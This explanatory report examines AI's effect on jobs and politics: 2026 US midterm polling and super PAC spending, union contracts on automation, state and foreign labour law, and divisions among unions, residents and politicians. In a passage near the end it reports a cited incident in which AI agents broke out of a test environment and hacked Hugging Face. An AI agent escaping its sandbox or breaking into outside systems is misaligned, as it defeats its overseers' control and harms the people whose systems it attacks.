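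The demand for a slower pace, which the worried minority of workers in Spain also made, may be more specific than the demand for protection. But some Americans who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast may have feared machines escaping human control, and their answers don't distinguish that fear from fear of unemployment.

### Does a warning change minds?

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people want more help when they believe AI job loss is close. They showed randomly chosen Americans different forecasts for the arrival of very powerful AI, some putting it only a few years away and one putting it decades away. The earlier dates led people to expect automation sooner but hardly changed their support for retraining or a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

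Zhang's earlier experiments on automation had a similar result. People may doubt the forecasts, or believe them but not think retraining would help. They may also have settled views on government spending that a paragraph about AI can't change. Golin and Rauh's warnings about people's own occupations had more effect, though the two teams asked different questions.

It is harder to change how people vote than how they answer questions about policy. Borwein and colleagues found that automation did not draw people to candidates who promised protection, but those candidates were imaginary. In the 2026 elections, Americans could for the first time choose among many real candidates who talked about AI.

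### What did candidates say about AI and jobs?

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for its clients, calls AI a newly prominent issue. It reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, rising utility bills that voters linked to data centres, and the safety of children who use chatbots.

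The most detailed count of the advertisements is *The AI Election* (2026), by the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies. It lists 136 races, including 100 of the 435 House races, in which campaigns criticised the industry or promised to hold it to account. The group counted 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones this time, after finding only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. The advertisements most often tied the industry to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, such as tax breaks for companies whose executives had given money to Trump.

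This doesn't prove that candidates neglected jobs. Tech Oversight searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". Neither "jobs" nor "AI" was on its published list, so the search could have missed advertisements about layoffs.

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and affordability, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). The policies Curi lists are a new federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban might prevent very large job losses later, but neither policy would help a clerk replaced by today's software.

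### How did the campaign groups fare?

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections but can't give money to candidates, fought over how to regulate AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its main known backer is another AI developer, Anthropic, which gave $20 million to its fundraising arm, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

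Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's law on large AI developers, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have helped defeat him without weakening his position on AI.

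In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the network's other spending in the general election went to safe seats, where the favoured candidate would probably have won anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

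Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that the industry's groups did poorly while the safety groups "won big". The claim about the industry's groups is easier to defend. Stan cites a tally of the closest races showing that most Republicans lost whichever side had backed them, so a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than their backer.

The results are also weak evidence about AI because, as Curi found, the two networks' television and online advertisements largely avoided the subject. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes AI groups changing tactics as both parties' voters turned against them.

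AI companies and investors paid for much of both campaigns, and they were arguing mainly about safety rules and whether states could make them, so this wasn't a contest between employers and workers either. A victory for Public First could lead to better testing of AI models and still leave employers as free to replace people as before.

### Did AI decide votes?

Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats to win. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, goes further in *A generative election* (2026), counting AI, data centres and technology billionaires among the election's biggest losers. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

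They disagree partly because pollsters asked such different questions:

| What people said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI or data centres are the most important issue in deciding my vote | under 0.5% | New York Times/Siena, October |
| AI is the most important problem facing the country | 3% | Reuters/Ipsos, October |
| Data centres were a major factor in my vote | over half | CBS News exit polls, November |
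| It is extremely or very important for the government to protect workers | about 80% | AP-NORC, September |

The first two figures come from Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, and the third from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A voter can name many major factors but only one most important issue. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill would probably answer "the economy" if allowed a single choice, so the low figures leave out some votes in which AI played a part. The CBS figure is too high, because people easily agree after the event that something mattered.

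The small group who put AI first could still matter in a close race. In a House district where 300,000 people vote, half a percent is 1,500 voters. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics is about putting together groups of voters who feel intensely about an issue, even if the groups are small. Gun control and abortion have had influence this way without being most people's top concern. But the Democrats' wins in 2026 were mostly too large and too widespread for 1,500 votes a district to explain them.

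Concerns about the economy and democracy, along with frustration with Trump, are a simpler explanation for most of the 2026 midterm result. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, and about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue, while three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). Many worried about the price of petrol and groceries. In the same poll, most voters seemed tired of and exasperated by Trump (PBS News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026).

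In the exit polls, most people who opposed having a data centre in their community voted for Democrats, but this is weak evidence that the issue moved votes. Most Republicans also opposed having one, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. For them, at least, disliking data centres did not outweigh party loyalty. Many Democrats who disliked data centres would presumably have voted Democratic anyway.

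Young voters were less likely to back House Republicans in 2026 than they had been to support Trump in 2024, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). National totals can't show whether the fall in hiring for entry-level office jobs contributed to this shift. Linking the two would require evidence that young people in occupations exposed to AI moved further from Republicans than young people in other jobs.

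Ballot measures show opinion more clearly, because voters could reject a data centre without changing party. Forty of the 41 measures went against data centres. Residents of more than 30 places in nine states approved bans, pauses or other restrictions, and Edgewater in Florida wrote a ban into its city charter. These places were not a random sample of the country, because people tend to organise ballot measures where opposition is already strong, and several votes concerned a particular project nearby.

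Hashim and colleagues note that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime, so campaign professionals evidently thought the subject was worth spending money on. They conclude that AI had a small but meaningful influence by adding to concerns about corruption, job loss and electricity bills. That fits the evidence better than saying AI had no influence or a decisive one, though nobody has measured how large the influence was.

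### How much of the hostility is about work?

Job loss is about as common a worry as anything else people fear from AI. In the 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 percent were concerned about permanent unemployment, 77 percent about AI being used to stir up political chaos, and 61 percent about the electricity it needs. In the AP-NORC poll, workers and human control tied. Most respondents must have had several of these worries, so the figures aren't shares of a single total.

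Job loss has fallen behind data centres as a political cause. A data centre is a visible building that a town can refuse to have, but residents can't vote on an insurer's claims software and may never learn that the insurer has bought it. Farm labourers also had a visible target in the threshing machine, but it stood in the barn where they would otherwise have worked. Blocking a data centre in Ohio does not stop an office next door from using AI that runs in Virginia.

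Bans on data centres could still help workers indirectly. The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If computing power became scarce and expensive enough, employers would automate more slowly, and Polanyi thought a slower pace of change was worth having. But companies can build elsewhere, and probably few of the people who voted for bans were thinking about clerks' jobs.

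Workers also care about electricity bills, but as customers rather than employees. In the 1840s the campaign for cheap bread competed with the Chartists for supporters, and Parliament met the demand for cheap bread first. Relief on electricity bills could similarly come before protection for jobs today. The Trump administration has reportedly drafted a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would pay the full cost of generating their data centres' power. If it worked, it would address complaints about bills but not about job loss.

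Distrust of technology companies is harder to separate from fear about work. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told IntelligentHQ that, judging by the last twenty years of technology, many Americans are "not convinced they're going to be the winners". Someone who expects AI to take their job while a few companies keep the profits has one grievance, though pollsters may record it partly as concern about employment and partly as concern about corruption.

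This mixture would not have troubled Polanyi, who expected people to resist markets not only as wage-earners but in other roles too. In his terms, the hostility to AI in 2026 looks like the beginning of a countermovement, though so far it is more clearly a defence of places and household budgets than of labour. Democrats who won by promising cheaper electricity now have to deliver it. Hashim's list of what the new Congress might pass includes safety standards, compulsory testing, legal liability for developers and pauses on data centres, but not severance pay, wage insurance or limits on layoffs.

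## What protection have workers won against AI?

Some American workers have won binding limits on how their employers may use AI, mostly by striking or threatening to strike. Dockworkers have the strictest limits. Film and television writers and actors have weaker ones, and hardly anyone in banking, insurance or consulting has any. American legislators have focused on notice and human review, which still allow employers to replace workers with AI. German and Chinese employees are better protected against dismissal, though mainly by labour laws that predate generative AI.

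These measures differ greatly in strength. Some limit or slow the replacement of workers, and some pay people who lose their jobs. Others only give workers a say in the employer's plans or require the employer to give them information.

### The dockworkers' limits on automation

In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union on the American East and Gulf Coasts, shut down container shipping there for three days. Its members went back to work after the employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, but the two sides had not agreed on automation. When talks broke down in November, the ILA told its members that automation, "whether full or semi, replaces jobs".

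The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and port employers compromised in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that ports could bring in more new technology but would have to hire workers when they did. Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, which covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

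Until 30 September 2030, the *Master Contract* of USMX, the employers' alliance, bars employers from developing fully automated terminals or using remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships. It also bars them from using automation, AI or quantum computing for clerical work, such as recording which containers arrive and leave, the kind of office task AI does well.

An employer that wants other new technology must notify the union before buying it, then negotiate staffing with the union's local branch. If they can't agree within 120 days, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. The dispute then goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. The whole procedure can take seven months or more. If an independent auditor finds that a terminal has broken the rules, the terminal pays $10,000 a day. The union may also withhold labour if the terminal refuses to admit the violation.

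The ILA did not win the ban on semi-automation it sought. The contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal can automate most of a job and stay within the rules. Terminals may use remote-controlled cranes to stack containers in the yard. Each new one needs at least one operator, but only while the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that one job per crane is still less labour than a conventional terminal needs. It also reports that the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116.

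The contract also compensates dockworkers for lost work. Since 1960, employers have paid a royalty on container cargo because containers eliminated so much loading by hand. Employers had capped the payments, but under the new contract they again pay on the full tonnage. This could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at busy ports.

### Hollywood writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Writers earn less for adapting existing material than for writing an original script, so studios could have generated a rough script with AI and hired someone to "adapt" it at the lower rate. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI text does not count as source material, so studios can't use it to pay the lower rate. Studios can't make writers use AI, and they must disclose any AI material they give writers (The A.V. Club, *Here's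 what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*). The guild kept the right to challenge the use of members' scripts to train AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

These terms make replacing a writer less profitable, but they don't require studios to commission scripts. In its summary of the next contract, the Writers Guild of America (2026) says that a contraction in the industry has reduced jobs and strained the members' health fund. The summary does not attribute the contraction to AI. Rescuing the fund became a main aim of the 2026 talks.

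That contract runs until May 2030 and keeps the 2023 protections. Its main addition on AI requires a company to notify the guild if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it has no veto and no guaranteed share.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023 and suspended its strike on 9 November. Its contract required studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of that actor, and to pay for its use. The contract was weaker on "synthetics", AI-generated performers who do not resemble any identifiable actor. A studio that wanted to use one had only to notify the union and bargain.

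The actors' union and the studios agreed a stronger contract in May 2026, without a strike, that runs until June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms. Studios promise not to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. If the union thinks a studio has broken this promise, it can go to arbitration and seek damages above the fee an actor would have earned. If damages were limited to that fee, a studio that broke the promise would at worst pay what it should have paid anyway.

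Nobody has defined "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The union expects the phrase to limit synthetics to a few unusual cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, but arbitrators may read it more loosely. Only 19.3 percent of eligible members voted on the contract.

Another new term protects the union's power to strike. Studios may not use an actor's replica during a strike if they would normally need consent for it and the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, studios could have replaced striking actors with replicas of them. But replicas count as human performance under the contract's test of whether a synthetic performer adds value. A studio can therefore still use them to cut the days an actor works, if it gets consent and pays what the contract requires.

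SAG-AFTRA has won similar rules on consent and pay elsewhere. In 2025, members approved contracts for commercials that the union called its strongest on AI so far (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Video game performers got comparable terms that summer after a strike of almost a year.

### A say at Kaiser Permanente

In August 2025 the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente reached an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster, who watched the talks, call the result the first comprehensive effort by a major healthcare employer to involve workers in every stage of AI decisions (*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, 2026). Kochan had presented both sides with a plan for involving workers before the talks began, so the three are not quite outside observers.

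Both sides wanted workers involved early but disagreed about how early. The unions wanted to take part as soon as managers identified a problem that AI might solve. Managers objected that some plans were confidential and that many departments made their own decisions about technology. The two sides settled on a national task force of five union and five management members, and on more training for the 3,500 existing teams in which staff and managers discuss how to improve their work.

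The task force in Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) can only make recommendations. Kaiser must inform the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, but workers can bring disputes about this only under their local contracts, not under the national agreement. Any protection against job loss comes from an older agreement on employment and income security. One expected outcome is "accelerated" adoption of AI, the opposite of what the dockworkers wanted.

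This could still be good for workers, because a nurse who helps choose a tool may get one that removes paperwork instead of nursing jobs. But that depends on Kaiser's managers listening, and the company's relations with its unions soon worsened. Kaiser Permanente (2026) reported two work stoppages before workers ratified their contracts in April, including a five-week strike in California and Hawaii. Kaiser and the unions had settled the AI terms months earlier, so those terms did not end the strike. The task force had until August 2026 to start work, so there is little experience to judge it by.

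### Smaller contracts and recent disputes

Some smaller contracts contain broader promises. According to a guide by the teachers' union AFT (2026), a 2026 memorandum forbids Eastern Illinois University to lay off union-represented staff as a direct result of using generative AI. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026) reports that a Washington bookshop signed a contract, covering seven people, under which AI may enhance employees' work but can't replace human labour.

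The university's promise is stronger than most, but the union would have to show that AI directly caused a layoff, and managers can usually cite a budget instead. The university could also leave a post empty when someone retires. In the payroll records on young workers, employers have mostly reduced staff by not filling empty posts.

Hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas have bargained for compensation instead. Their 2023 contracts give them $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. A cook with ten years' service would get $20,000, which is less than a year's pay.

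The disputes continued into December 2026. Lindsay's *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift* (2026) reported that Reuters journalists voted overwhelmingly to authorise a strike after a year of talks, then reached a tentative contract with a 12 percent pay rise and limits on AI. Public employees in Ontario, Canada, were also demanding AI terms. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) described an arbitration ruling there as a sign of employers' resistance.

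### How many workers can a contract protect?

In 2025, 14.7 million Americans belonged to a union, or 10.0 percent of employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Membership is lowest in many of the industries where AI can do most of the work:

| Group of employees | Union members in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Government | 32.9% |
| Transport and warehousing | 13.6% |
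| All private employers | 5.9% |
| Workers aged 16 to 24 | 4.7% |
| Professional and technical services | 1.3% |
| Insurance | 1.2% |
| Finance | 0.8% |

Union contracts also cover some workers who haven't joined, so coverage is slightly higher than membership. CEPR, a research centre in Washington, puts coverage at 6.8 percent of private-sector employees. But an insurance company with 1,000 employees has, on average, about 12 union members. If they walked out, they could not stop claims processing the way dockworkers can stop a port.

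The dockworkers, writers, actors and Kaiser employees together number roughly 260,000, fewer than two in every thousand American employees. This gives an idea of the scale but is not the total, because other unions also have AI clauses.

The protection a contract gives workers also depends on the government enforcing it. In March 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to ignore the contracts and bargaining rights of nearly a million of their own employees (Jacobin, *US Union Membership Actually Held Steady in 2025*, 2026). Many of those employees still count as union members in official figures.

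Two research groups close to the labour movement want Congress to extend bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* recommends the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would make it easier to form unions. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (2026) favours bargaining for a whole industry at once. Under an industry-wide agreement, an insurer that kept its clerks would not have to compete with one that had replaced them. Knitters faced the same problem in 1811, when hosiers who kept to voluntary agreements had to compete with others who ignored them.

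### California's bills on automated management

California's legislature has twice tried to stop employers from leaving disciplinary decisions to software. The first bill, SB 7, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and required them to tell employees and job applicants when they used one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. He objected to its "overly broad restrictions", according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Another firm, Fisher Phillips, notes that he also criticised the requirement to give notice even for routine digital tools.

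The legislature passed a second version, SB 947, on 31 August 2026. It would require a person to verify any dismissal or disciplinary decision that rested mainly on software. It would also let employees find out whether their employer had used AI against them and ask to see the data, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, 2026).

SB 947 regulates how an employer reaches a decision but leaves the employer free to cut the job. Such a law would help a warehouse worker facing dismissal because of a faulty productivity score. It would do little for a clerk whose work software can do, because a manager could check that the software works and then dismiss the clerk.

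### Laws that reserve work for people

Bills to keep people in driverless vehicles would have protected jobs more directly. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature voted to require a trained human on board heavy driverless lorries. Governor Newsom vetoed both bills, arguing that the state's regulators could already deal with safety. Texas allows companies to run such lorries with nobody on board.

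States have passed a few laws that reserve work for people, mostly in licensed professions or government. In 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Legislators presented the ban mainly as protection for patients, but it also protects therapists' work. Illinois also barred community colleges that year from using AI as the only instructor for a course. New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, regulates state agencies' use of automated decision-making systems and protects agency employees from displacement by those systems.

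Like the medieval guild rules that Polanyi described, these laws restrict who may do a job. They are easier to pass for jobs where the public already expects a qualified person, such as therapy or teaching, than for jobs like invoice processing, where few customers do.

### Counting AI layoffs

In 2025 New York added a question to the form that employers must file before a large layoff, asking whether automation or AI contributed. Hardly any employer ticked the box in the first year. AI may have caused few of the layoffs, but employers also had good reason not to report it, and the answer does not change what they owe the workers.

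A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, which Congress has not passed, would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter, along with the jobs they decided not to fill because of AI. The data on unfilled jobs would be more useful, since most of the harm appears to have occurred there, but it would also be easier to hide because no one is dismissed. In California, a bill on monitoring AI job losses was still under consideration in June 2026, according to Marr (2026) in *Punching In*.

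Better counts of AI-driven job losses could help people connect a lost job with AI, though counts alone would not protect anyone. Voters displaced by earlier automation often struggled to link their job losses to automation.

### The executive order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It instructed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money.

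Only Congress or the courts can override a state law, so an executive order can't repeal one. Congress has been reluctant to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a budget bill provision that would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. Congress has not passed the new federal law that the order called for to replace the states' rules. Legislators in Illinois and California have kept passing AI bills since the order.

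The order may still have discouraged some states from acting, though this is hard to observe. It proposed letting states keep rules on child safety, data centres and their own use of AI, but listed no exception for workers. A federal law with these exceptions might leave New York's protection for state employees in place but override a rule for private employers.

### Consultation and severance in Europe

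German employees can elect a works council to represent them in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer must tell the council about plans to use AI and get its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor performance or behaviour. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council can bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense.

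When a German employer with a works council plans large dismissals, it must negotiate over them with the council and agree a "social plan" to compensate the people affected. A conciliation committee can impose a plan. The council can't veto a decision to replace people, but these rules make replacement slower and more expensive. Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council, and small staff cuts do not trigger a compulsory plan.

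The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Only a person, not an algorithm, may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can demand an explanation and a review of the decision. The directive also makes it easier for them to claim the rights of employees. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so it is too early to see results. The rules on accounts do not protect drivers who lose work to driverless taxis.

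The EU's AI Act will require employers to inform workers before using high-risk AI on them, for example to assess their performance. The requirement is only to inform them. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

### Dismissals in China

China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss someone when the circumstances behind the contract have changed so much that neither side can carry it out. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published a model case about a man who had collected map data by hand. His employer switched to AI and dismissed him on this ground. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's business decision, not an outside event. A Hangzhou court took a similar view in a case made public in April 2026, about an employee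 who had refused a large pay cut after AI took over his work.

These rulings do not forbid employers from automating. Model cases guide other arbitrators but do not bind them as a statute would. The same law also allows large layoffs after a major technological change, provided the employer first tries to change the contracts and consults the staff. China has no independent unions to bring cases, so an employee generally has to complain alone. Still, anyone who wins can get twice the normal severance or ask for the job back.

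Suppose an insurance office with 200 employees dismisses 40 clerks because software can do their work, and each has been there for ten years. The minimum legal protection differs widely:

| Where the office is | What the employer must do first | What each clerk gets |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law, no union | Nothing, because the 60-day notice rule starts at 50 people | Nothing beyond unemployment insurance |
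| Germany, with a works council | Negotiate with the council and notify the employment agency | Severance under a social plan, often about 5 months' pay |
| China | Consult the staff for 30 days and report to the authorities | 10 months' pay for most employees, or 20 if the dismissal is unlawful |

If the office instead waited for 40 clerks to leave and did not replace them, it would owe nothing in any of the three countries.

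### Has anything slowed displacement?

The docks offer the best evidence that a contract can slow automation. On the West Coast, a 2008 agreement recognised employers' right to automate. The employers' association there, PMA (2019), says this "paved the way" for two automated terminals in Southern California. On the East and Gulf Coasts, where dockworkers belong to a different union and their contract prohibits full automation, no port has fully autonomous cranes, Labor Notes reports.

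The contracts probably explain part of this difference. But the ports of Southern California also handle far more containers than most eastern ports, which makes automation more worthwhile. Semi-automated cranes have also spread in the East despite the contracts. A comparison of two coasts is too limited to show how many jobs the ban saved. The ban also concerns cranes more than AI, and the clause on clerical work is too new to have a track record.

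The evidence is weaker still for office work. French law makes dismissal much harder than American law does, yet employers in both countries have responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people. Protection against dismissal therefore doesn't seem to explain why established employees have kept their jobs so far. It might even hurt beginners, if employers become more cautious about hiring them because cutting staff later is difficult.

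Demands for protection have produced binding limits on displacement in only a few places. The dockworkers' terms and the few laws that reserve work for people clearly set such limits. The actors' terms do too, though an arbitrator could weaken them. German and Chinese law compensates people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause. Kaiser's task force, SB 947 and New York's layoff form set no binding limit on displacement.

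To find out whether AI clauses work, researchers would need to compare hiring and dismissals over several years at similar offices with and without the clauses. American banks and insurers have few offices with such clauses to study, because about one in a hundred of their employees is in a union.

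## Who is leading the response to AI?

Nobody leads the whole response. Residents who oppose data centres have won the most, but they are mainly defending their electricity bills, water and land. Unions care more than anyone else about jobs, yet some are campaigning alongside AI companies. Politicians on the left and the populist right want to restrain the industry. The campaigners with the most money worry mostly about AI that escapes human control.

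| Group | What it mainly wants | Main strength | Is protecting work its main purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Limits on employers' use of AI, or more construction work | Members, contracts and strikes | Yes, but each union puts its own members first |
| Left-wing politicians | A pause on data centres and a ban on superintelligence | Seats in Congress | Partly |
| Populist right | Protection for children, families and communities | Republican voters | Rarely |
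| Residents | No data centre nearby, or stricter terms for one | Local votes | No |
| Religious leaders | Moral limits on technology | Authority across parties and classes | Partly |
| AI safety campaigners | Binding rules for AI developers | Money, much of it from Anthropic | No |

### Unions for and against the industry

Bomey (2026) reports in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, is asking state legislatures to stop employers from using AI to watch workers. The federation also wants a person to oversee any decision AI makes about health care. Neither demand would limit how many people an employer replaces with AI.

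The Teamsters, a union outside the AFL-CIO that represents many lorry drivers, go further by trying to keep robotaxis and driverless lorries off the road unless a human "safety operator" is on board. This would protect jobs directly, but most voters don't drive for a living, so the union also argues that driverless vehicles endanger the public. The companies reply that human drivers kill and injure too many people to be kept on once the machines are safer. If the companies are right, the Teamsters lose their best argument that they are protecting anyone besides drivers.

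Construction unions have taken the industry's side on data centres. In September 2026, unions representing electricians, plumbers, iron workers, sheet-metal workers and insulators joined OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) describes it as a multimillion-dollar coalition that will campaign in seven states to prevent construction bans.

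The unions have good reasons for this. Ginny Hogan, in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), cites an industry survey estimating that union members do about a third of data-centre construction, three times their share of all construction. Spending on data centres has more than quadrupled since 2020. About 700 union members were building one campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle, with thousands more expected. AI gives electricians well-paid work now, while the people who may lose work to it later mostly work in other occupations and belong to other unions or none.

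Stephen Lerner, who helped organise more than 100,000 janitors in the 1980s and 1990s, thinks the construction unions are making a mistake over data centres. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he writes that 80 percent of American construction workers belonged to unions at the end of the Second World War and only 11 percent do now. When union members went to build the Washington metro in the 1970s and 1980s, he says, non-union firms took over more of the city's ordinary building work. He fears that data centres will have the same effect nationally, and argues that unions grow when they join movements larger than themselves.

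The metro is only one example, and construction unions declined for many other reasons. But according to the figure Hogan cites, data centres account for only 2.3 percent of American construction spending, so even a long data-centre boom would not rebuild unions across the industry.

The AFL-CIO has tried to keep both sides together. Its June 2026 convention passed a resolution that acknowledged AI's threat to workers but held that "responsible data center growth" was possible with union labour. Arthur Wheaton, a labour specialist at Cornell University, told Bomey that "there is no single voice for labor". In *Some Nevada unions love data centers*, Reynolds (2026) found that some unions in the state were asking for more projects and others for a moratorium, though the disagreement had not yet caused a serious rift.

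### Residents against data centres

The share of Americans who opposed a data centre in their area rose from 49 percent in March 2026 to 61 percent in July, according to surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Governors responded. In July, New York's Kathy Hochul stopped new permits for the largest data centres while the state wrote rules for them. Greg Abbott of Texas, who had courted the industry, halted approvals in August, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania tightened the rules.

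Few of these residents started out as critics of AI. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about electricity, water, land and noise. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black environmental organisers had been fighting the industry over pollution for years. In Texas, where a tax break for data centres may cost the state $3.3 billion, people in rural counties also objected to the subsidies. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, that these residents saw the people closing their schools "also giving billions to data centers".

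Concern about jobs is part of the opposition to data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) includes the economic impact of AI among voters' concerns. But the industry could probably win over many opponents without offering anything to displaced workers. In a poll of Ohio by the American Infrastructure Alliance, 67 percent had an unfavourable opinion of data centres and 18 percent a favourable one. The numbers reversed when the pollsters described data centres whose owners promised to keep electricity cheap, create jobs and pay taxes. The alliance has an interest in that result, and the poll doesn't show whether owners would keep those promises.

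### Sanders and the argument on the left

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, is the best-known politician opposing the AI industry. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed pausing all new data-centre construction until the country had safeguards for AI. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the government had set up a strict safety system. Congress has passed neither proposal. Both could protect jobs by slowing AI down, but neither is mainly a labour measure.

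That month Sanders also appeared with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Javaid (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, says the aim was to get Congress to curb AI faster. At the event, Sanders complained that the public had been given almost no say in the AI revolution, according to Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una “Asamblea Pro-Humanos”* (2026).

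Some of Sanders's natural allies think warnings about superintelligence distract from what AI companies are already doing to workers. They call such warnings "criti-hype", the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on a product's exaggerated reputation and adds to it. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, defends Sanders, arguing that a danger can be real even after false alarms. Phillips cites a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Phillips also notes that many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell, such as the governor of the Bank of England, who is worried about banks' computer systems.

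Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, takes the other side in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that researchers who fear extinction are sincere. But he argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that talk of extinction makes AI look important enough to deserve enormous investment. Branko Marcetic likewise urges people to look at the damage AI is already doing in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026).

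Seymour's point about goals doesn't settle much, because the agents got into Hugging Face's systems whether or not they had goals. His point about investment is stronger, though a warning can be good for business and also true. Whether warnings help workers depends on what people demand in response. A pause on advanced AI would give clerks more time, even if its supporters thought only about extinction, but compulsory safety tests would not.

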